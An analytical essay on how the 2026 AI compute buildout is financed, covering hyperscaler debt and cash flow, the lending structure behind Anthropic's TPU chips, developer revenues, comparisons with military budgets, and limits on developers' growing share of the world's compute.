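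Alphabet's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative figure in its 22 years on the stock market. In the third quarter it fell to minus $9.07 billion, although analysts had expected it to come close to breaking even, The Standard (2026) reported. Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled, and the finance chief said that capital expenditure would increase significantly in 2027. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in a day, taking about $500 billion off its value, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Amazon's shares also fell, despite its fastest cloud growth in almost five years, because its free cash flow over twelve months had sunk to minus $42.4 billion.

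These companies are still very profitable, since buying a chip reduces cash at once but reduces profit slowly. If a company spends $10 billion on chips and writes them off over five years, its cash falls by $10 billion this year but its profit falls by only $2 billion. Alphabet earned $26 billion in the same quarter that it burned $9 billion in cash. High profits are therefore weak evidence that the spending is sound, because most of the cost of this year's chips has not yet been deducted from profit.

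S&P expects the six companies it follows to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to ChannelWise. Moody's thinks most of them can take on more debt. But it counts $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which are not included in the roughly $770 billion it measures as their debt. About $1 trillion of the commitments are data-centre leases that have not yet started.

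### What borrowing costs now

By Fitch's count, the five hyperscalers sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year until 2024, then $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion in 2026 up to 11 November. A later article, also titled *KI-Anleihen* (2026), cites market data that put the 2026 figure above $370 billion, about a fifth of all the bonds US companies sold with an investment-grade rating, which means that rating agencies consider default unlikely. The two counts define the market differently, but both put borrowing at well over twice the 2025 level. Companies have also sold shares, and Alphabet raised $85 billion that way, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

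Whether the five companies can raise enough depends on how fast they want to grow. At the latest quarter's pace, their operations bring in about $800 billion a year, and growth of 23% would raise that to roughly $950 billion in 2027. The consensus spending plan of $1,129 billion would exceed this by about $180 billion, before dividends and maturing debt. Fitch estimates that the five might sell another $280 billion of bonds in 2027, which would cover that gap. This is a large sum but not an implausible one, since US companies sold $1.88 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the first ten months of 2026.

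Under that plan, however, compute would grow much more slowly than it has recently. If spending rises 46% and chips improve 1.49x a year, hyperscalers can buy about 2.2 times as much compute as the year before. To buy 4 times as much, they would have to increase spending 2.7x, to nearly $2.1 trillion. The gap would then be about $1.1 trillion, or 60% of what US companies with good credit borrowed in those ten months. No forecaster in the table above expects hyperscalers to attempt this. Frontier developers can still increase their own compute faster than the total supply for a while by renting a larger share of it.

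Lenders are also charging more. A Meta bond issued in November and due in 2056 paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, up from 1.3 points on a similar bond in April. Government borrowing has itself become expensive, with the ten-year US rate at 4.92% on 24 November, according to *Tech-Anleihen* (2026). According to a Bank of America analyst, the extra interest on ten-year hyperscaler bonds rose by about half a percentage point during the year, compared with about 0.2 points for strong industrial companies outside AI. So lenders are charging AI borrowers an additional premium, but it is small. An extra percentage point on $280 billion would cost $2.8 billion a year, a small amount for these companies.

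Weaker borrowers face higher interest rates. On 2 November Oracle, whose S&P rating is one step above junk, sold bonds at 7% to 8.65%, as *Oracle-Anleihen und Alphabet-Anleihe* (2026) reported, while Alphabet borrowed in euros at rates starting from 3.7%. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, which had been on the market only since April, yielded almost 18% by 25 November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

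High interest rates raise the rent that chip owners must charge. If a rack of chips loses 28% of its value in a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, an owner who borrows the full price at 6% must collect 34% of that price in rent to break even that year, before paying for power and staff. At 18% the owner must collect 46%, so rents would have to be about a third higher. Expensive credit would therefore stop neoclouds from expanding well before it stopped Microsoft, though a new loan secured on chips might well have a lower rate than the old bonds' yield suggests.

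Share prices have fallen too. By 17 November Oracle was down about 65% from its 2025 peak, CoreWeave more than 73% and Nvidia about 35% from its October high, according to 金融界's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026). Anthropic went public at $83 a share in the third week of November, and days later the shares touched $73.85. Besides AI finance, investors were reacting to new tariffs, rising inflation and midterm elections that made tighter rules for data centres likely, and Nvidia's board had just removed and then reinstated its chief executive. But bond investors stayed wary even on the day his return sent shares sharply up, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing*. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

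### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic could not have bought its chips with its own earnings. About $35 billion of the debt funding its $50 billion building programme pays for one set of Google's TPU chips. Epoch AI has traced how the deal works.

1. Anthropic commits to leasing more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. The arrangement keeps the lease, the racks and the debt in one place, apart from everybody's other business.
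3. The lenders are investment funds that Apollo manages, together with Blackstone and several banks. They committed $34.5 billion but release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with around $24 billion due out by summer 2027. The debt never runs far ahead of the equipment.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from every TPU system deployed, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Lenders receive the proceeds, and Broadcom makes up what is still missing on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

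The debt comes in three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

The 5.75% rate mostly measures lenders' trust in Broadcom rather than in Anthropic, because they lose money only if Anthropic defaults, the racks sell for less than the debt owed, and Broadcom can't or won't pay the difference.

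The 8.5% rate is more informative, because class B lenders are in effect relying on Anthropic's rent. The racks give them little security. Racks worth $34.5 billion when new would be worth about $25 billion after a year at 28% depreciation. If Anthropic repays the debt in equal instalments, about $28 billion would still be outstanding then, and nearly all the money from a sale would go to classes A1 and A2.

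By a rough calculation, if investors expect to recover nothing after a default and want the same average return as class A2, the additional 2.75 points would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five years. If they expect to recover half, the risk could be twice as high. Investors usually also want extra return for bearing risk, which lowers these estimates. Epoch AI cautions that the gap between the two rates reflects both Broadcom's guarantee and the order of repayment, so it is only an upper limit on the guarantee's value.

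Neither rate shows that lenders would finance Anthropic alone on this scale, because they put 13% of the money into the unguaranteed class and agreed the terms before the autumn sell-off. Oracle has had to pay up to 8.65% on ordinary investment-grade bonds, so an unguaranteed claim on a young company would probably cost more than 8.5% today.

The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud firm Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that backing, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York, carries an interest rate of 7.75%. Citigroup examined three Fluidstack projects backed by Google's parent, Alphabet, and found credit quality ranging from investment grade to nearly junk, depending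 on terms such as the tenant's right to leave, according to iTiger.

Besides providing guarantees, Broadcom is helping to fund Anthropic's chip rent. Exhibits to Anthropic's share prospectus show $42 billion of Broadcom notes for this purpose, with 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the full amount compounded for five years, Anthropic would owe about $65 billion.

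### What the developers earn

All of these contracts depend on future revenue. The figures for current revenue vary widely in reliability, and the most reliable are from Anthropic's annual accounts. Its 2026 results come from interim accounts, which are normally unaudited. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its revenue figures come from press reports, which often cite unnamed people.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Spending on compute | Where the revenue figure comes from |
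|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | about $6.8 billion (from press reports) | annual accounts in its prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | interim accounts, unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion | interim accounts, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2026 | over $40 billion a year, at August's pace | about $50 billion for the year | press reports |

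Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives the annual figure, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the third-quarter revenue. The press reports have proved reasonably accurate. One that You and Bye used put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion by the end of July, and the third-quarter revenue in the filing works out at $68 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its compute bill, unlike in 2025. The company still lost $567 million on operations in the third quarter, after earning $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of capacity secured at short notice, at much higher prices than under long contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Its net loss over nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but that is mostly an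 accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a larger liability for them as the company's value rose.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter, when revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. Demand for its coding tools may be nearing saturation, or the slowdown may have been temporary. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to a period when rivals' models were more attractive and expects growth to pick up again. Growth of 47% a quarter would compound to 4.6x a year, well above the roughly 3x at which spending has to grow, but one quarter can't show whether that rate will hold.

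### Is it a bubble?

The case for a bubble begins with suppliers funding their own customers. Amazon has put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon more than $100 billion for computing. RTTNews' *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026) reported that Amazon also sold $54 billion of bonds in connection with its investment in OpenAI, another cloud customer. Nvidia has financed so many buyers of its chips that some call it the "central bank of AI". When a supplier funds its customer, the money comes back as sales, which help the supplier raise more. Lenders then treat the customer's contract as proof of demand. The International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 deals in which about $650 billion of debt depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according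 to Blake's *CoreWeave Debt Hits $51B, Nasdaq Drops 2.1%* (2026).

The assets are also short-lived. A chip that loses 28% of its value each year keeps a tenth of it after seven years. But 61% of the debt that hyperscalers issued in 2026 matures in more than seven years, and 28% in more than twenty. Dubach argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that as running a model gets cheaper, existing chips may become uneconomic before their owners have written them off.

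The guarantees could all fail together. Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic could not, most likely because demand for AI had fallen. That fall would also cut Broadcom's chip sales, and the racks would sell for little because other failed tenants' racks would be on sale too. Holding one guarantee from Broadcom and another from Google therefore does little to spread a lender's risk. The exposure could also grow, because Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe Anthropic's chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, that would mean about $690 billion of debt and $580 billion of guarantees from Broadcom.

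Healthy sales don't refute any of this either. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard points out that investors were similarly reassured by strong demand, heavy investment and growing profits in 2000, when the dotcom bubble had already begun to burst. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did, according to The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*.

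Most of the money now comes from people who use the product. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Over nine months its customers paid $33.2 billion, while its compute cost about $18.8 billion in total. Circular funding may explain how Anthropic could order so much capacity, but it can't explain that revenue. OpenAI is in a weaker position, since its customers were paying less in August than its compute costs over the year, and investors must supply the rest. Some of Anthropic's revenue may also be fragile, because an unknown part comes from developers who use Claude's output to train competing models, which the company is trying to stop.

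This writer's hypothetical lender is less worried about chip lifetimes than one might expect, because chips lose value quickly only when something better is available.

Old chips continue to bring in revenue while the shortage lasts. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware, so its existing racks would be worth running even if growth stopped. Long bonds are also less risky than they look, because they are backed by the whole of Alphabet or Microsoft and also pay for buildings and power equipment. Loans that depend directly on chips, like Anthropic's, run for about five years.

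The guarantees made so far look affordable. Google's guarantee covers part of $15.2 billion of debt, and Alphabet earns more than that in a quarter. Broadcom's $29 billion is a heavier burden, but still limited. The risk of joint failure comes mainly from financing the next 20 gigawatts, if lenders keep accepting the same few guarantors.

In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic deals that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Later evidence supports this for the strongest borrowers. Alphabet's €6 billion bond sale in November drew more than €17 billion in orders. But Epoch based its conclusion on a single developer whose revenue then soared, and on loans made before the sell-off. The conclusion does not apply to neoclouds, because their lenders now demand far more.

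The harder test is whether Anthropic can grow enough to pay for its existing contracts. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing, in contracts that run as far as 2045. Anthropic had to pay about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise.

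Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. To keep compute at 59% of revenue, its share in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $175 billion a year, 2.6 times its current pace. It would get there in two and a half quarters at 47% growth a quarter, in five at 20%, and in ten at 10%. Anthropic has time to wait for that growth, because the $131 billion of cash it held before its share sale would pay for the five deals for more than a year with no revenue at all. However, Google can make $30 billion of its support depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that money just when its sales fell short.

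## How does AI spending compare with defence budgets?

If investors stop paying for larger models, governments could take over, as they already fund armed forces that earn almost nothing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that the world's military spending in 2025 was $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of world output. The highest current estimates put the cost of a frontier training run at about $2 billion. On this argument, a government that thought AI would decide future wars could pay for runs hundreds of times larger.

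The argument clearly holds for a single training run at today's prices. But OpenAI's yearly compute bill is already larger than most countries' military budgets, and the five largest hyperscalers invest about three quarters as much as the US military spends. How much scaling public money could fund therefore depends on how much of the industry a state would have to pay for.

### The sums side by side

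The national figures below come from SIPRI, and the US budget figures come from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since 2025. US fiscal years run from October to September.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World military spending | $2,887 billion | 2025 |
| US Department of War, request | $1,450 billion | fiscal 2027 |
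| US Department of War, enacted | $1,009 billion | fiscal 2026 |
| United States, all military spending | $954 billion | 2025 |
| Capital expenditure of the five largest hyperscalers | $772 billion | 2026 |
| China, military | $336 billion (estimate) | 2025 |
| Russia, military | $190 billion (estimate) | 2025 |
| Capital expenditure of Meta | $125–145 billion | 2026 |
| Germany, military | $114 billion | 2025 |
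| India, military | $92 billion | 2025 |
| United Kingdom, military | $89 billion | 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute bill | about $50 billion | 2026 |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | $38 billion | one-off |
| A frontier training run | $0.5–2 billion | 2026 |

A $2 billion training run would take 0.2% of the US defence budget for fiscal 2026. Twenty-one countries have military budgets above $20 billion, so any of them could pay for the run with less than a tenth of that budget.

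A developer needs much more than one training run a year, though, and only ten countries spend more on their armed forces than OpenAI spends on compute. The five hyperscalers' total for 2026 exceeds the combined 2025 military budgets of China, Russia, Germany and India ($732 billion). If they spend the $1,129 billion that analysts expect in 2027, their total will exceed the US defence budget for fiscal 2026.

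The best-known comparison covers only one company, Meta. Its capital expenditure exceeds every national military budget except those of the United States, China and Russia, according to *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026), published in Fortune. SIPRI's figures are consistent with this. Even $125 billion, the low end of the range reported in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (Gerut, 2026), is more than Germany spent on its military.

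But Hong compares the top of Meta's planned spending range for 2026 with military budgets for 2025. Meta actually spent $72.2 billion in 2025, which would have ranked ninth among those budgets, between Saudi Arabia and France. German military spending grew 24% in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would bring it to about $141 billion, close to the top of Meta's range. Hong's claim is true as worded, but Germany may well regain fourth place when 2026 spending is compared.

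SIPRI converts national defence budgets to dollars at market exchange rates, which understates how large a force China or Russia gets for its money, because wages and many materials cost less there. This matters less when comparing those budgets with AI spending, since AI chips sell for dollars on a world market and a state would have to pay that price.

### How much of the money could a government move?

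Most of a defence budget goes on things that a government can't quickly stop paying for.

| US Department of War account | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, request | Part of the 2027 request that needs a separate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military pay | $197 billion | $205 billion | none |
| Operations and maintenance | $355 billion | $431 billion | $48 billion |
| Procurement | $219 billion | $413 billion | $156 billion |
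| Research, development and testing | $209 billion | $344 billion | $125 billion |
| Construction, housing and other | $29 billion | $58 billion | $21 billion |
| Total | $1,009 billion | $1,450 billion | $350 billion |

Pay, operations and maintenance took 55% of the fiscal 2026 budget, and cutting them means discharging soldiers or grounding aircraft. Money for AI would most naturally come from procurement and research, which took $429 billion. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure is 1.8 times that, and slightly more than the $757 billion that the administration wants for procurement and research in 2027. That request would raise the two categories' share of the budget to 52%, from 39.5% in 2024, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026).

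Procurement money is also already in use. A tenth of the fiscal 2026 procurement and research accounts would be $43 billion, less than OpenAI's compute bill. The 2027 request includes $16.2 billion for the Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, and $6.1 billion for the B-21 bomber. Cancelling both would free $22.3 billion, enough to build about 0.6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity, or about half of what OpenAI added in 2025.

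Unlike warships, commercial data centres also earn revenue. A company like Anthropic can use income from one generation of chips to help buy the next, whereas a military data centre needs legislators to approve new funding each time. That is a heavy burden because chips lose value quickly, while a submarine can serve for decades.

However, a government can benefit from revenue if it supports commercial data centres instead of building its own. It could guarantee loans to a developer, as Broadcom and Google have done for Anthropic, and pay only if the developer defaulted. The Department of War already wants $20.2 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital, which uses federal credit to draw private investors into national security projects. A guarantee could support much more construction than the same sum in cash. It helps most when lenders are nervous, but it doesn't help with a model that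 the state wants to keep secret and that has no customers.

### Manhattan and Apollo

AI spending is usually compared with two projects: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. The US Congressional Research Service (2009) put the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo at $98 billion over 14, both in 2008 dollars. Adding roughly half for inflation brings these to about $33 billion and $150 billion. OpenAI will spend more on compute this year than the Manhattan Project cost in total, and Meta may invest nearly as much as Apollo cost in total.

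The US economy was much smaller in 1944 and 1966, so peak-year spending is better measured as a share of that year's national output.

| Project | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP | Same share of GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1% | 0.4% | $122 billion a year |
| Apollo alone | 2.2% | 0.4% | $122 billion a year |
| All of NASA during Apollo | | 0.8% | $244 billion a year |

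The third row and the dollar figures for the Manhattan Project and NASA come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI. Some accounts give Apollo's peak as 0.8% of GDP, but that figure covers all of NASA's spending at the time.

Carey's 2018 forecast set the US government's ceiling at 1% of GDP, which he took to be roughly the Manhattan Project's peak. The project reached 1% of federal spending, not of GDP. Using its actual share of GDP would have lowered his ceiling from $200 billion to about $80 billion.

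Both precedents are now small compared with private investment. The analysts forecast that the five hyperscalers will raise their capital expenditure by $357 billion in 2027. An Apollo-scale programme would cost $244 billion, less than that one-year increase.

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with US energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The government spent $118 billion on energy research over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo. But the programme's share of federal spending peaked at 0.5%, and most observers consider it less successful than the other two. There are many possible reasons for this, but the case suggests that a national project shouldn't be judged by its total budget. A state could spend as much on AI as the US spent on Apollo, but spread it over several decades and never pay for one exceptionally large training run.

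### How large could a US national project be?

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model at the time, xAI's Grok 3. They assumed that the government would combine the private sector's AI resources in one project, with ample money and political support. They were estimating what physical limits would allow and did not predict that such a project would happen.

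Their first calculation starts from NASA's peak share of GDP:

1. The project invests $244 billion a year for three years and spends 80% of it on hardware.
2. In the first year, a dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. That improves 1.3x a year.
3. All the chips work on one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
4. They achieve 40% of their rated speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in step 2.

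The result is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho made a second estimate from Nvidia's sales. If the government pooled the AI chips already in the United States with those that American buyers were on course to acquire, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They calculated that a 100-day run on those chips would use around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The speed assumptions from their first calculation would give about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to their headline estimate.

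Berg and Ho concluded that power would be less of a bottleneck than chips, even though a run on one site needs all its electricity there. They estimated that the chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Developers had recently planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas capacity for 2027, and the government could speed up construction using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first.

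The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low, because it appears to assume that chips doing 40% of their rated arithmetic draw only 40% of their rated power. Chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity, and the servers in the earlier BLOOM calculation averaged 75% of their maximum power. At 75%, the project would need about 14 gigawatts, well over the planned gas capacity. Epoch AI's later figure of $38 billion per gigawatt also suggests a higher number, since spending $244 billion a year for three years would pay for about 19 gigawatts. Supplying that much power by the end of 2027 would be far harder, though the project could spread the training run over several sites.

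Private spending has also changed the comparison since 2025. Berg and Ho's project would invest $732 billion over three years, and the hyperscalers alone are investing more than that in 2026. Yet no developer is known to be planning a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for next year, because the companies divide the chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers. A government could help mainly by pooling those chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even with no extra money, and bring progress forward by about a year.

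A rough calculation shows how far extra money would go if chips were freely available. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI does, and the state adds S billion. To keep compute growing 4x a year, spending has to grow about 2.7x a year, so the extra money covers

years of growth = ln((50 + S) / 50) / ln 2.7

Spending the same share of GDP today as the Manhattan Project did ($122 billion) would cover 1.2 years of growth, and matching NASA's share would cover 1.8. The whole US defence procurement and research budget for fiscal 2026 would cover 2.3 years. The entire US defence budget, if given to one developer, would cover about three years.

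State funding would therefore allow a large jump in capability but could not sustain the trend for long. On the 5x trend, a single run in 2030 would need 90 gigawatts of data centres, which would cost $3.4 trillion to build at today's prices. That is more than the whole world spent on its armed forces in 2025. But the United States could easily afford the 2030 run that Matsuoka projects on his slower path.

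### What governments spend on AI now

Until recently, the US government spent very little on AI compared with the industry. The large tax and spending law of July 2025 included $250 million for AI at Cyber Command, $450 million for autonomous systems in naval shipbuilding and $200 million to speed up the Pentagon's audits with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI, Cyber Programs*. The Department of Energy got $150 million to develop "transformational" AI models, less than a third of the lowest estimate for one frontier training run. The AI items MeriTalk lists add up to about $1.3 billion. Agencies also pay for AI out of their ordinary budgets, so the total was higher.

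The request for fiscal 2027 is much larger, with $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Of this, $46.0 billion would go to a "sovereign AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres, with commercial capacity available in a surge. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) puts the part for supercomputers and secure data centres at $29.5 billion. That would buy about 0.8 gigawatts of capacity, less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The $46.0 billion is also meant to cover several years.

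Congress has not voted for this money. Funding for the Arsenal is part of the $350 billion that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by a simple majority. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported that Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called another reconciliation bill with defence money "not an option", and that Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, agreed. The administration was still seeking the money in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

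China and Europe are harder to compare, because public money reaches AI through many funds and levels of government. China set up the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) to invest in chip making over many years. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for up to five large AI data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if each chip were as powerful as two H100s, the five sites together would have less computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Neither fund is a yearly AI budget, and neither includes secret military programmes.

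No government is publicly known to spend as much on AI compute as the leading American developers. Governments have mostly chosen to buy AI from companies instead. The US military's GenAI.mil platform, for example, gives military staff access to commercial models that companies have already paid to train.

### Would rivalry unlock the money?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that it would. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would grow sombre as they realised that AI was a decisive military technology and that China was pursuing it. They would then ask whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for AI. Berg and Ho note that as early as November 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI its top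 recommendation.

Recent military budgets suggest that a government can find money quickly when it feels threatened. In 2025 Germany exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its constitutional "debt brake", which limits the budget deficit to 0.35% of GDP. It can now borrow far more for defence, and has promised to raise military spending from 2.3% of GDP in 2025 to 3.5% by 2029. Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, spend much more, an estimated 7.5% and 40% of GDP respectively.

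An AI project would be cheap by those standards. An Apollo-scale programme would raise US military spending from 3.1% of GDP to 3.9%. If the government borrowed all $244 billion at the ten-year rate of late November, it would pay about $12 billion a year in interest. SIPRI estimates that China spends 1.7% of GDP on its military. If China matched the American share, it would spend roughly $280 billion more a year. National debt makes such programmes less popular, but it would not prevent either country from paying for one.

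Political agreement is harder to get. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that AI will require vastly more spending and will be essential to military competition. But it denies that the state must therefore take over, because electricity, aerospace and the internet also mattered to armed forces without becoming secret government projects. A reader objected in a comment that those industries had no single hard step for a state to control. Nuclear weapons had one, because enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide, and AI may be similar because it needs huge training clusters.

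The comment gives governments a good reason to watch or restrict the clusters, but control doesn't require public funding. A government can regulate a privately owned data centre, reserve some of its capacity or order it not to serve a rival. As long as private investors pay for the clusters, governments can get much of what they want from AI without spending $244 billion a year of taxpayers' money. They would have a stronger reason to pay if investors withdrew, or if they wanted a model that no company would build.

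The dispute over the 2027 budget shows how AI might fare against other military needs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the $350 billion in reconciliation funds, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect its purchases of cheap drones. "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast," he said, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. Even if Congress passes a bill, money approved this way can run out. The defence programmes in the 2025 law may become one-off purchases unless later ordinary budgets fund them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Trump’s ‘Big Beautiful’ Defense Spending Last?* A lapse in funding would be especially damaging for a data centre, because its chips need replacing every few years.

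Chip supply is the strongest objection to the idea that public money would remove the cost limit. New chip factories are so slow to build that a state project would at first mostly take chips that companies would otherwise have bought. If it bid for them openly, it would push up prices and get less compute than Berg and Ho calculate, a problem they acknowledge. It could use emergency powers to get chips ahead of other buyers, but the total number of chips would stay the same. China also faces US export controls, which restrict which chips it can buy at any price.

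Pooling existing chips is quicker, but companies would lose the use of them. A government could limit the damage by taking only chips that don't serve customers. Most of Anthropic's compute is in this category, so the government could take over a lot of capacity without immediately cutting off the company's income. The company would then struggle to develop its next model, and its lenders would have to decide whether to finance more chips that the government might also take.

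A severe enough threat would probably persuade Congress to pay for an Apollo-sized AI project. But a conflict over Taiwan, one of the most likely threats of that kind, could also stop the factories there that make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

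## How long can AI spending outgrow the economy?

Lenders, shareholders and taxpayers all draw on the same world economy, which grows by a few per cent a year. The largest hyperscalers have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. Growth that fast has to end, because otherwise AI would eventually take up everything the world produces. How soon it has to end depends mainly on how fast spending grows, and much less on how large it is today.

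The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's because their share of the world's AI chips has also grown. That source of growth will probably run out before funding does.

### A larger share of the world's chips

The growth of one developer's compute has two parts:

growth in the developer's compute = growth in the world's compute × growth in the developer's share

OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3x, so OpenAI's share of the total rose by about a third. In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI asked how long developers could keep gaining share like this.

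The answer depends on how much compute the largest developers already use. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. The table compares the 16 million with estimates that Epoch AI published in September for the five developers with the most compute.

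| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
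| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

Most of the world's AI compute therefore probably went elsewhere. Google and Meta run huge recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Smaller developers, companies that serve openly available models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics use much of the rest.

You's example starts with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute. Theirs grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, so

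share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

They would hold 40% of the world's AI compute after about two and a half years and 84% after five (he rounds this to about 80%). After 5.6 years they would need every AI chip in the world. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total, even if nobody had cut spending.

The example is probably too generous, because the total now seems to be growing more slowly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The stock tripled in 2025 partly because earlier sales had been small. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. The two developers' share would then rise 1.6x a year and pass 80% in just under three years.

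All five developers together can sustain this growth for even less time. If each kept increasing its compute 4x a year while the world's total AI compute grew 2.5x a year, they would need all of it by early 2028. Some of them must slow down before then.

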